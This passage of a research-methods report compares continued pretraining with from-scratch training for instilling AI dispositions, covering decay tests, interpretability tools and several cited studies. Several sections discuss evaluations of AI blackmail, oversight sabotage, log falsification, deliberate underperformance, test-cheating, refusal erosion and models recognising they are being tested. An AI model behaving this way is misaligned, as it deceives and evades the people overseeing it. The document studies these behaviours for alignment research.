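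The researcher should also test the intervention in both directions, with one set of documents that encourages the disposition and a matched set that discourages it. If neither set changes the model's score, the checkpoint may be hard to change, or the dose may be too small. If only one does, the score may already be near its maximum or minimum, or the checkpoint may have already trained on a lot of one kind of text, which nobody can check when the corpus is private.

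In Tice and colleagues' continued runs, the documents about misaligned AI moved the base model by 1.23 in log-odds, about a quarter as far as the documents about aligned AI moved it the other way. The starting rate was near the middle, so a floor or ceiling effect doesn't explain the difference. The checkpoint may have leaned towards aligned answers already, or the extra training may have pushed both arms in that direction. A control arm would have helped separate these explanations.

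### The decay test

To measure how much of an effect is due to recency, the researcher can train both arms further on the same neutral text and track how the gap between them changes. For the 7-billion-parameter example, a reasonable start would be 2 billion tokens at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, after a short warmup. The learning rate matters as much as the number of tokens, since even a superficial effect would survive at a rate near zero. At each measurement, the researcher can lower the rate to zero on a copy of each arm, test the copies and discard them. The main runs take about 104 GPU-hours for the two arms together and cost about $180.

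Suppose (the numbers are invented) that two sets of documents both lower misaligned answers by 23 points compared with the control.

| Neutral tokens since the documents | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23 | −23 |
| 250 million | −12 | −19 |
| 500 million | −7 | −17 |
| 1 billion | −3 | −16 |
| 2 billion | −1 | −16 |

A test straight after training would have ranked the two sets equally, but the first set's effect was mostly temporary, while the second kept about 70% of its effect and had stopped fading. The test can't show whether the first effect faded through ordinary forgetting or a pull back towards pretraining, but either way it would be a mistake to report 23 points as an estimate of the from-scratch effect.

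The choice of neutral text can change the result. Seawell and colleagues found that helpfulness training and coding training left models with different levels of animal compassion, and the gap held for two datasets, two training methods and every language they tested. The safest choice is text from the original pretraining mix, without documents on the subject of the intervention. Repeating the test on a different kind of text, such as code, would show whether the decay depends on the text used.

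Even a gap of zero doesn't prove that the effect is gone. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behavior, trained it away until the score was near its original level, then trained them towards it again. The longer the first round lasted, the faster the models relearned the behavior, even though they started the last round with similar scores. The relearning check for filtered branches is therefore useful here too, and would involve training both arms on a small number of the new documents after the decay test.

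Nobody has yet shown that the effect left after a decay test predicts the from-scratch effect. The closest evidence comes from Minder and colleagues, who trained models further on chemistry, and Sam and colleagues, who did so on mathematics. Both studies included models with early interventions, but the results for those models were mixed, and the further training used fine-tuning examples rather than pretraining-style text. A decay test also doesn't replace a test after post-training.

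## Checking what changes inside the model

Two models can give the same answers through different internal mechanisms, which may affect how each responds to later training. Researchers describe a model's internals in terms of features (patterns of activity that represent something, such as deception) and circuits (connected components that together produce a behavior). Continued pretraining might alter the features and circuits behind a behavior, or only change when the model uses them.

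### Rewriting, switching or adding

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model, mostly in small synthetic settings. The models usually learned a small "wrapper" on top of their underlying capabilities, which rarely changed. A few updates on a related task brought back capabilities that had seemed lost. Continued pretraining often uses far more text, so it may alter the underlying capabilities more. It could also add new features and leave the old ones unchanged.

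| What training does | Reversal | Generalization | Response to later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites old features | Slow, because the model has to relearn the old behavior | Wide, wherever the model relied on those features | Lasts unless later text changes the same features |
| Changes when the model uses them | Fast, within a few updates | Patchy; unfamiliar prompts may bring back the old behavior | Fragile, even if the later text is unrelated |
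| Adds new features | Depends on how strongly the old features still compete | Limited to inputs that activate the new features | Durable if later text doesn't activate them |

These are tendencies, so a researcher should test more than one. For reversal, the relearning check described for filtered branches is suitable.

### What each tool can show

Linear probes are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Sam and colleagues, for example, trained probes to recognize harmful text. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

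Probes can also miss differences between networks. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers on two tasks in opposite orders, then gave both the same long final phase of training. With 25 labeled examples per class, probes on the two networks differed in accuracy by about 1 percentage point. With 500 examples, the gap was only 0.09 points, although the networks' activations still differed.

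Subtracting average activations, the method behind persona vectors, can also give a direction for misalignment.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes such a direction from 50 pairs of answers and cautions that the direction may also reflect the answers' content or style. Researchers can also subtract one model's activations from another's at the same layer on identical prompts, as in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Subtraction works for a checkpoint and its continued version, but separately trained models may arrange the same computation differently across their neurons (*Unraveling Syntax*, 2025).

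Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids that problem by comparing which inputs each model treats as similar:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column centered on zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the activations match apart from rotation and overall scale. In Mutlu's experiment, 16 of 20 pairs reached nearly equal accuracy, but their average CKA was only 0.86 and they disagreed on 3% of test images. A longer run of 50,000 shared updates did not remove the difference. Any such score needs a baseline from ordinary reruns, because Park (2026) found in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* that CKA varied substantially even between models trained on the same task with different random seeds.

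After using CKA to find which layers differ, a researcher can freeze those layers in a new run to test whether the effect depends on changes to them. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* describes this approach.

Weight differences are most useful when both arms start from one checkpoint. Subtracting the control's weights from the treated model's removes the changes they share. For each weight matrix, the researcher can then calculate how much of the remaining difference lies in its r strongest directions:

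share = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where the σs are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. If a few directions account for nearly everything, the change has low rank, which would fit a simple switch but not prove one. LoRA produces low-rank changes by design.

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that midtraining on about 27 billion tokens changed over 90% of a model's weights, while reinforcement learning changed about 5%. Reinforcement learning also kept centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of representations are, above 0.998. These figures suggest that midtraining changes models more broadly, but they don't show which behaviors depend on the changes. The share of weights changed also doesn't measure the rank of the change, because a rank-one change can alter every weight in a matrix.

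A crosscoder is a dictionary of features learned from two models at once. It describes both models' activations with the same short list of active features, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares the lengths of those directions:

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_new‖)

A feature with R near 0.5 is shared by both models, one near 1 belongs to the base model, and one near 0 belongs to the further-trained model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can also use such a dictionary to separate features that training amplified, weakened or redirected. This method comes closest to answering whether further training rewrites existing features or adds new ones.

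Crosscoders tend to find too many shared features, especially when the models differ a lot. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), some supposedly shared features pointed in opposite directions in the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a partial fix, which reserves part of the dictionary for shared features so that the rest can capture differences. Checkpoints from one run are easier to compare, though *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports more unused dictionary entries when the checkpoints are far apart in training.

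The tools so far mostly find correlations. To test whether a model uses a direction, a researcher can remove it from the activations h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If this changes the behavior more than removing random directions does, the model was probably using v. If removing a direction that training added brings back the old behavior, the old circuit probably survived. The persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced through pretraining are candidates for such a test.

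### Early exposure makes a skill last longer

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing of training affects how well a skill survives in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text. They then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of music text until the models stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens of chemistry text. In some runs, they also mixed up to one pass of the music text into pretraining. They call the music stage post-training, but it is continued pretraining in the broad sense.

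All the models predicted music about equally well after the music stage. After the chemistry stage, those with more early exposure had forgotten less.

Feng and colleagues then held the number of music tokens fixed, so that each model trained on the collection exactly once, either during pretraining, in the later stage, or split between the two. The earlier specialist-text experiments lacked this comparison. Leaving all the music for the later stage gave the best initial score, but moving some of it into pretraining improved retention after training on chemistry. They conclude that a split works best, although they also report that retention improved consistently as more of the music moved into pretraining.

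Early exposure also helped in three other combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data. At 1 billion parameters, it still improved the tradeoff between retention and new learning for music and a modern instruction mix, but not noticeably for an older instruction dataset.

A test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model fits these results. Feng and colleagues trained its instruction-tuned version on chemistry and measured how much of its instruction data it forgot. Among examples the model had predicted equally well before this training, it forgot those already familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the others. This evidence is weaker because familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

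### A linear model of the difference

To explain the results, Feng and colleagues analyze a two-layer linear network, whose output is W₁W₂x for an input x. The tasks share a set of features, but a feature's strength can differ between tasks. Invariant features have the same strength in every task. Inconsistent features are active in every task but have a different strength in music. Specialized features are active only in music.

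The argument is easiest to follow for one feature of strength s, with equal weights in both layers. Gradient descent then changes it at the rate

ds/dt = 4 × v × s × (a − s)

where v is how much the training inputs vary along that feature and a is the strength the task needs.

1. **Pretraining.** All strengths start near zero, and features with the largest v × a grow fastest. Web text has v = 0 for the specialized features, so the model never learns them. If music makes up a share α of the text, a specialized feature that needs strength β grows in proportion to αβ. With a large enough β, even a small share is enough for it to overtake the inconsistent features before pretraining ends.
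2. **Music.** A feature with s = 0 stays at zero. The late-only model therefore has to fit music by changing the inconsistent features, while the early model can use the specialized ones.
3. **Chemistry.** The specialized features again have v = 0, so they stay as they are. The inconsistent features move to the strengths that chemistry needs, which undoes the late-only model's progress.

In an invented example, music needs strength 2 on an inconsistent feature and 20 on a specialized one, while web text and chemistry need 1 on the inconsistent feature.

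| After music, then after chemistry | Late music only | 10% music in pretraining as well |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the inconsistent feature | 2, then 1 | 0, then 0 |
| Strength of the specialized feature | 0, then 0 | 20, then 20 |
| Squared error on music | 400, then 401 | 4, then 4 |

Only the late-only model forgets anything, as the theory predicts. But the early model is also far better before chemistry begins, whereas the language models were about equal at that point. The theory therefore explains the forgetting but not why early exposure made so little difference to the language models at first.

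The published assumptions also contradict each other. One requires β to be less than half of c, the minimum gap between the strengths that music and web text need on an inconsistent feature. Another requires αβ to exceed α times the strength music needs there, and that strength is greater than c. The proof doesn't need the limit on β, so the main conclusion holds without it.

However, zero strengths stay at zero only in this idealized linear model. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a simple nonlinear network can learn a missing feature during fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues measured only their language models' losses, so it is still a hypothesis that those models stored early and late music in different features.

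### Models that match and then diverge

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a hidden difference between models that differed only in late training. They started from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint at 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on 500 million more tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy: general web text, differently filtered web text, mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussions of values and AI conduct, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them.

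Every copy then trained on the same 100,000 example conversations, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%, and they also scored similarly on general skills and following instructions. Lu and colleagues then gave both copies identical further training and measured

erosion = refusal rate before − refusal rate after

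| Further training | Web text: refusal lost | Safety text: refusal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs rated by AI | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Preference pairs rated by people | 9.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |
| AI-rated pairs, on a Pythia model | 25.3 points | 10.5 points |

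The figures average three runs of post-training. Both copies learned the two mathematical tasks equally well, so the safety-text copy didn't keep its refusals by learning less. However, it refused more harmless requests and scored about a point lower on general skills. Among the other copies, only the one trained on educational text showed clear but partial protection. Training on discussions of values gave no consistent benefit, even though they contained more refusal phrases than the safety text, so copying those phrases probably doesn't explain the protection.

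The order of training also mattered. A copy trained on filtered web text and then safety text lost an average of 21 points of refusal across the three tests, compared with 36 for a copy trained in the opposite order. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' result, but they scattered music through pretraining and measured retention of the music itself. Lu and colleagues used one concentrated block of safety text and measured refusals learned from later conversations. Early exposure may last when it is spread through pretraining, even if the effect of a single block fades.

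Protection also depended on the starting checkpoint. With the same 500-million-token window, protection fell from 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. A 5-million-token window at the earliest checkpoint also had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues attribute both results to the window's share of all training so far. But later checkpoints are also more mature, and a smaller window contains less safety text, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of that share. For a finished Olmo 3 model, 500 million tokens would be about 0.008% of pretraining, so the protection might not appear.

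The internal checks did not find a cause. In one pair of runs, preference training changed the two models' weights by almost the same amount and their activations by similar amounts. A direction associated with refusal did not clearly separate the models. These checks rule out the explanation that the safety-text copy barely changed, but a crosscoder or circuit analysis might still find a difference.

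### Circuits during continued pretraining

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on invented biographies and tracked how the models' circuits changed. To find the circuit at each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to recalling the new facts, then kept enough of the most important connections to retain over 70% of the whole model's performance.

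The circuits changed in two phases. At first, importance quickly concentrated in fewer connections, and attention heads that help retrieve a person's details appeared in the middle and later layers. The set of connections then stabilized while recall kept improving. The researchers attribute this later improvement mainly to richer representations in the earlier layers. In GPT-2 Small, circuits with the connections found after the transition eventually performed 54% better on average than circuits with the earlier connections.

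This is evidence that continued pretraining can reorganize circuits as well as switch existing ones on. But the models were learning new facts, not replacing an existing disposition, and no model was trained from scratch for comparison. A connection can also become important because the model uses an old component in a new way, so the changes don't prove that training built new features.

Park's experiment comes closer to comparing the two designs. A small model learned seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities and developed an internal map of them. Park then fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities, with old data mixed in. To test whether the model had added the new cities to this map, Park trained a linear probe to recover the coordinates of real cities and applied it to the invented ones.

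The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning tasks included estimating distances as when they did not. A model trained on the invented cities from the start placed them as accurately as any other cities. Late training can therefore store the same information differently from early training, though it doesn't always. Comparing behavior on only the fine-tuned tasks would not have revealed the problem, because the poorly placed cities mainly hurt performance on other tasks.

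### The missing comparison for dispositions

No published study appears to have compared the internals of models from both designs for a disposition. In the online discussion of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, its authors call measuring the effect on model internals one of their main priorities. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could make the comparison with little new training:

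1. Take the unaltered assistant, the one with aligned documents throughout and the one with continued pretraining. In each, compute a direction from the same pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, remove it, and measure how the model's choices change. Removing random directions provides a baseline.
2. Train all three on the same small set of documents about misaligned AI, and track their choices in log-odds. At the speed estimated earlier, 100 million tokens would take about 3 GPU-hours per model.
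3. Train a crosscoder on the unaltered and continued base models, which share most of their training. A second crosscoder could compare the unaltered model with the one trained from scratch on aligned documents, but its shared features would need more checking.

The two treated assistants had similar rates of misalignment after post-training. If the continued one returned to its old behavior much faster, those rates would not reflect a difference that matters to anyone who trains the model further. Researchers would have better grounds for using continued pretraining to study this disposition if both assistants resisted that return equally and the same kinds of features controlled their choices.

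## Choosing between a larger continued model and a smaller one trained from scratch

A researcher with a fixed budget often has to choose between training a small model from scratch and continuing the training of a much larger one. The researcher knows the small model's full training history, but the model can't carry out the long tasks in which deception or power-seeking would matter most. The larger model can carry out those tasks, but the researcher can't change its earlier training, and the developer often hasn't disclosed it.

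One research group has now made both choices. Tice and colleagues chose to use their compute to train several 6.9-billion-parameter models instead of fewer, more capable ones. They acknowledge that more realistic tests would require long inputs, tool use and agentic work, all beyond their models. Their organization, Geodesic Research, later announced that it was moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining can serve the same purpose and lets it build on larger, more capable open-weight models.

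### What an equal budget buys

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The table shows how many such runs use the same compute as one from-scratch run. The last column adds 4 billion tokens of post-training to every model, whether continued or trained from scratch.

| One run from scratch | Operations | Equivalent 70B runs | Equivalent 70B runs, with post-training |
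|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 21 | 4.3 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 54 | 11 |

Post-training greatly changes the comparison because it takes four times as many tokens as the continued run, and the large model uses more compute per token. The compute for one 6.9-billion-parameter run from scratch would cover about 11 large runs with full post-training, or about 43 with a short post-training of 258 million tokens. The smallest from-scratch run uses less compute than a single large model with full post-training, so continued pretraining doesn't always save compute.

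At the speed assumed earlier, training the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 260 GPU-hours. Dividing Tice and colleagues' 20,000 GPU-hours by 54 gives about 370, which is probably the safer figure because a model spread over many GPUs tends to train less efficiently. Ordinary training with AdamW also needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. For 70 billion parameters, that is 1.1 terabytes, or at least fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs before counting the activations.

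Mixture-of-experts models need memory for all their parameters, but only the active ones count towards the computation. Training Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has about 4 billion active parameters, on a billion tokens therefore takes less compute than training a dense 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same number.

### Spending the extra runs

A from-scratch experiment needs a treated run and a control. At Tice and colleagues' scale, the pair costs as much as 22 large continued runs with full post-training. A researcher could divide them like this:

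| Use | Runs |
|---|---|
| Main documents and control, four runs of each | 8 |
| Matched documents that encourage the opposite behavior | 4 |
| Two smaller doses, two runs of each | 4 |
| Treated and control arms at a second peak learning rate | 2 |
| Treated and control arms with different post-training | 2 |
| Treated and control arms in an unrelated model family | 2 |

If results vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single from-scratch pair estimates the effect with a standard error of 4.2 points. Four runs per arm reduce it to 2.1. But repetition only reduces noise. Suppose the researcher wants to know how the documents would affect a large model trained on them from scratch. Then

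error of the small from-scratch estimate = (effect in small model − effect in large model) + noise

error of the large continued estimate = (effect of late documents − effect of early documents) + noise

Adding more continued runs cannot remove the timing difference in the second equation, so a precise estimate could be further from the truth than a noisy one.

Cheaper runs let researchers test more settings. In their work on inoculation midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues trained nine versions of a 120-billion-parameter model on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of documents that confine unsafe behavior to a marked context. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the version trained on 300 million tokens gave such advice outside the marked context 26% of the time, compared with 38% for the version trained on 1.8 billion. In the main experiment, a separate model trained on a different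 300-million-token sample did so 21% of the time, so differences of about 5 points between the nine versions may be noise. The best number of tokens could not have been predicted, and almost no research group could have afforded to find it with nine from-scratch runs.

O'Brien and colleagues tuned the recipe only at 120 billion parameters, and it did not transfer well to other sizes. They found no consistent benefit at 30 billion. At 550 billion, the documents reduced other kinds of misalignment but hardly affected harmful advice. Some of the budget for a larger model should therefore go towards tuning the recipe again.

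Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar difficulty with Gemini 3 Flash. The team spent many weeks on midtraining without positive results and often saw severe losses of capability. They eventually improved behavior on most tests outside the training distribution, which included agentic tasks and long adversarial conversations. They suspect that it helped to start from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a post-trained one.

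### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI researchers tested whether the effect Tice and colleagues had found would also appear in a more capable model and on realistic tasks. They started with a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, after standard pretraining. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and a second on as many documents about misaligned AI, with no other text mixed in. A third copy did not get this extra training.

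All three copies then went through the same reasoning post-training, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that any difference in behavior would be easier to trace to the documents. The finished models scored about the same on tests of science and programming, and about as well as the researchers expected for their size.

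The alignment tests fell into three groups:

- **Questions.** These were the multiple-choice questions from the original study, including the textbook questions without matching documents.
- **Chat.** Seven tests covered compliance with OpenAI's specification, deception in conversations selected from real ChatGPT traffic, concern for human well-being, broad misalignment, blackmail, sabotage of oversight, and questions about the model's goals.
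- **Agentic tasks.** One set measured covert rule-breaking and deliberate underperformance. Another gave the models impossible coding problems, which they could pass only by cheating.

| Test | Aligned against misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Aligned documents better | Model without documents in between |
| Blackmail | Aligned documents better | Clear benefit from adding documents |
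| Concern for human well-being | Misaligned documents better | Clear benefit from adding documents |
| Other five chat tests | Similar | Documents equal or better |
| Agentic tasks, on average | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The differences on the questions were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned answer much more often than the original models did. Agentic results varied more by test than the averages suggest. The model trained on aligned documents did best on tests of collusion with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents.

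The chat results are evidence against the idea that models simply imitate the AI systems they read about. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment a more prominent concept, helping the models learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. But the third model wasn't trained on other text in their place, so the benefit might have come from extra training on documents of any kind. Training a fourth copy on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject would have tested this.

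Documents about misaligned AI also seemed to help in Tice and colleagues' study, but only when the model trained on them throughout pretraining. OpenAI's model trained on them late and still improved on some tests. Whether these documents help or hurt may therefore depend on the post-training and the test as well as on timing.

### Why the effect faded

OpenAI did not train a comparison model from scratch, so its result isn't evidence that training on the documents from the start would have worked better. At least six explanations for the result are still possible.

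| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The dose was too small | Larger doses lasted longer in some of Baines and colleagues' models | Smaller doses changed agentic behavior in other studies |
| The run had no replay | Most successful studies replayed ordinary text | General capabilities were normal afterwards |
| The documents came too late | Only early reflections improved Minder and colleagues' models on dilemmas | Late documents reduced blackmail by Claude models |
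| The model was too large | Larger models reverted faster in one set of fine-tuning tests | Charter documents worked only above a certain size |
| Post-training overwrote the effect | Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of charter documents | Claude models kept their gains through reinforcement learning |
| The original effect was narrow | Effects shrank as the tests moved away from the documents | The textbook questions still showed a difference |

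Missing replay is the least convincing explanation. It might have damaged the model's general abilities, but the capability tests showed no damage, and the effect on the questions persisted without it. Missing replay could still have made the lessons more superficial. Repeating the run with half replay would test this and take little compute.

The evidence about post-training is better. Baines and colleagues midtrained a Gemma 4 model on charter documents. After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, it followed the charter 34 points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning, its lead was only 8 points. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The control received less midtraining,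 so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but the model clearly retained knowledge from the documents that did not govern its choices.

The Claude results contradict this less strongly than they appear to, because both the reinforcement learning and the documents were different. Kutasov and colleagues used environments that targeted harmlessness, so the later training rewarded behavior similar to that in the documents. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers to math and coding problems. Anthropic's documents explained the values in Claude's constitution and included stories showing the reasons for a character's decisions, whereas most of Tice and colleagues' documents described one choice in one situation.

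A narrow original effect is therefore a plausible explanation, especially in combination with unsuitable post-training. Tice and colleagues never tested their from-scratch models as agents, so OpenAI's agentic results don't contradict theirs. Researchers could investigate further without any new pretraining by giving the released 6.9-billion-parameter models the open-ended questions that O'Brien and colleagues have since adapted from the original multiple-choice ones. If aligned documents throughout pretraining improved the answers but continued pretraining did not, timing would be a stronger explanation. If neither did, the original result would look narrow in both designs.

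The larger model is also more likely than a small one to recognize that it is being tested, so some of the apparent advantage of a realistic test may be lost. OpenAI notes that training on documents about AI misalignment could make a model better at spotting tests without making it better aligned.

### A decision procedure

The choice depends mainly on the claim the researcher wants to make. These questions should come before any decision about size:

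1. **Can the smaller model do the task?** Give an existing model of that size a harmless version, such as reading a set of emails and sending the right reply. If it usually fails, a low rate of harmful actions would reflect incompetence, and the experiment needs a larger model.
2. **Does the experiment remove data?** If so, train from scratch or start from a checkpoint that somebody else has already trained on filtered text. A larger finished model has learned from more of the unwanted text, and its size doesn't help.
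3. **Is the claim about how a disposition first forms?** Train from scratch and save many early checkpoints. A finished checkpoint can't reproduce the early exposure that changed the internal representations of Sam and colleagues' models.
4. **Is the claim about changing an existing model?** Continue the model in question, or the closest available base model. A from-scratch run would answer a different question.
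5. **Is the claim about adding data throughout pretraining?** Use a small from-scratch pair if a simple test is enough, and the combined plan below if the behavior needs a capable model.

Some claims can only be tested on a model that has advanced capabilities and has never been trained on certain data. One example is the claim that removing stories about deceptive AI from the training data would stop an agent from deceiving its supervisors. A small model trained from scratch without the stories can't perform the agent's task, and a large pretrained model has already been trained on them. Researchers should narrow the claim unless they can pay to train a large model from scratch or get a suitable filtered checkpoint from a developer.

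### Calibrating small and testing large

The combined plan uses a pair of small models trained from scratch to estimate the effect of timing, then a pair of larger models trained further from released checkpoints to test realistic behavior. The plan also runs at least one shared test on all the models, which is easy enough for the small ones.

1. Train two 3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, with 500 million tokens of the new documents spread through one run and control documents in the other.
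2. Continue the finished control on the same 500 million tokens of new documents with an equal amount of replay. Train a matching continued control, and run each arm three times.
3. Apply the same continued recipe to a 70-billion-parameter base model, again with three runs per arm, after checking the learning rate on the control.
4. Give every model the same post-training, then the shared test. Give the large models the agentic tests too.

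Minder and colleagues reported 6,300 GPU-hours for each from-scratch run at this size, so the two from-scratch runs in the first step take 12,600. The large runs take about 7,800 with post-training, and the rest adds a few hundred. The total of about 21,000 GPU-hours is close to the compute used for one of Tice and colleagues' complete runs, or half that used for a pair.

The shared test gives a rough estimate of the effect nobody measured:

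large from-scratch effect ≈ large continued effect + (small from-scratch effect − small continued effect)

In an invented example, the documents reduce misaligned answers by 24 points in the small from-scratch model, 16 in the small continued model and 20 in the large continued model. Adding the 8-point difference between the small models to the large continued model's 20 gives an estimated reduction of 28 points for a large from-scratch model. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, this estimate has a standard error of about 5.5, and the 8-point correction has a standard error of about 4.9. The correction could easily be due to chance, because the from-scratch pair still has only one run per arm.

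The formula also assumes that timing matters equally at both model sizes. That would have been wrong for Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, where early insertion's lead grew from about 4 points at the smaller size to 19 at the larger. The correction therefore shows the direction of the timing effect more reliably than its magnitude. A second pair of runs, each training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens for roughly 630 GPU-hours, would give some warning if the gap grows with model size.

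Small runs can also mislead because of their settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two web datasets in a 125-million-parameter model. They explain this with the approximate change in test loss after one update:

change in test loss ≈ −η × (g_test · g) + ½ × η² × (gᵀHg)

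Here η is the learning rate, g and g_test are the gradients on the training and test text, and H is the curvature of the test loss. At a very low rate the first term dominates, so the better dataset is the one whose gradient points towards lower test loss. At higher rates the curvature term can reverse the order. Lowering the rate at least thirtyfold made the small model rank 23 datasets in nearly the same order as tuned 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.95.

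That remedy suits comparisons of loss better than tests of dispositions, because a model trained at such a low learning rate may learn too little for its answers to be meaningful. For the calibration pair, the researcher should use a normal learning rate and, if the budget allows, repeat the continued arms, which take less compute, at a second rate.

Before interpreting the large pair's agentic results, the researcher should check that the documents haven't damaged the model in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models that other researchers had trained to show particular behaviors. Many followed instructions less well and expressed less consistent preferences than their starting models. In one group trained on synthetic documents, 15% of answers mentioned fictional names from those documents, often in response to unrelated prompts. Commenters disputed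 how serious the damage was, since some of the models were never meant to be normal assistants. The checks still take little effort, and they should include harmless tasks that require tools, because Google DeepMind found that a model that had lost the ability to call tools could appear to be refusing to misbehave.

If the results from the two small designs agree and the large model improves on both the shared test and the agentic tasks, the researcher has reasonable evidence that adding the documents throughout pretraining would also help. If the large model improves only on the shared test, as in OpenAI's experiment, the next step should be to try different documents or post-training rather than a large from-scratch run. If the small designs show opposite effects, the large model's result applies only to adding the documents late in training, and repeating the experiment would not change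 that.
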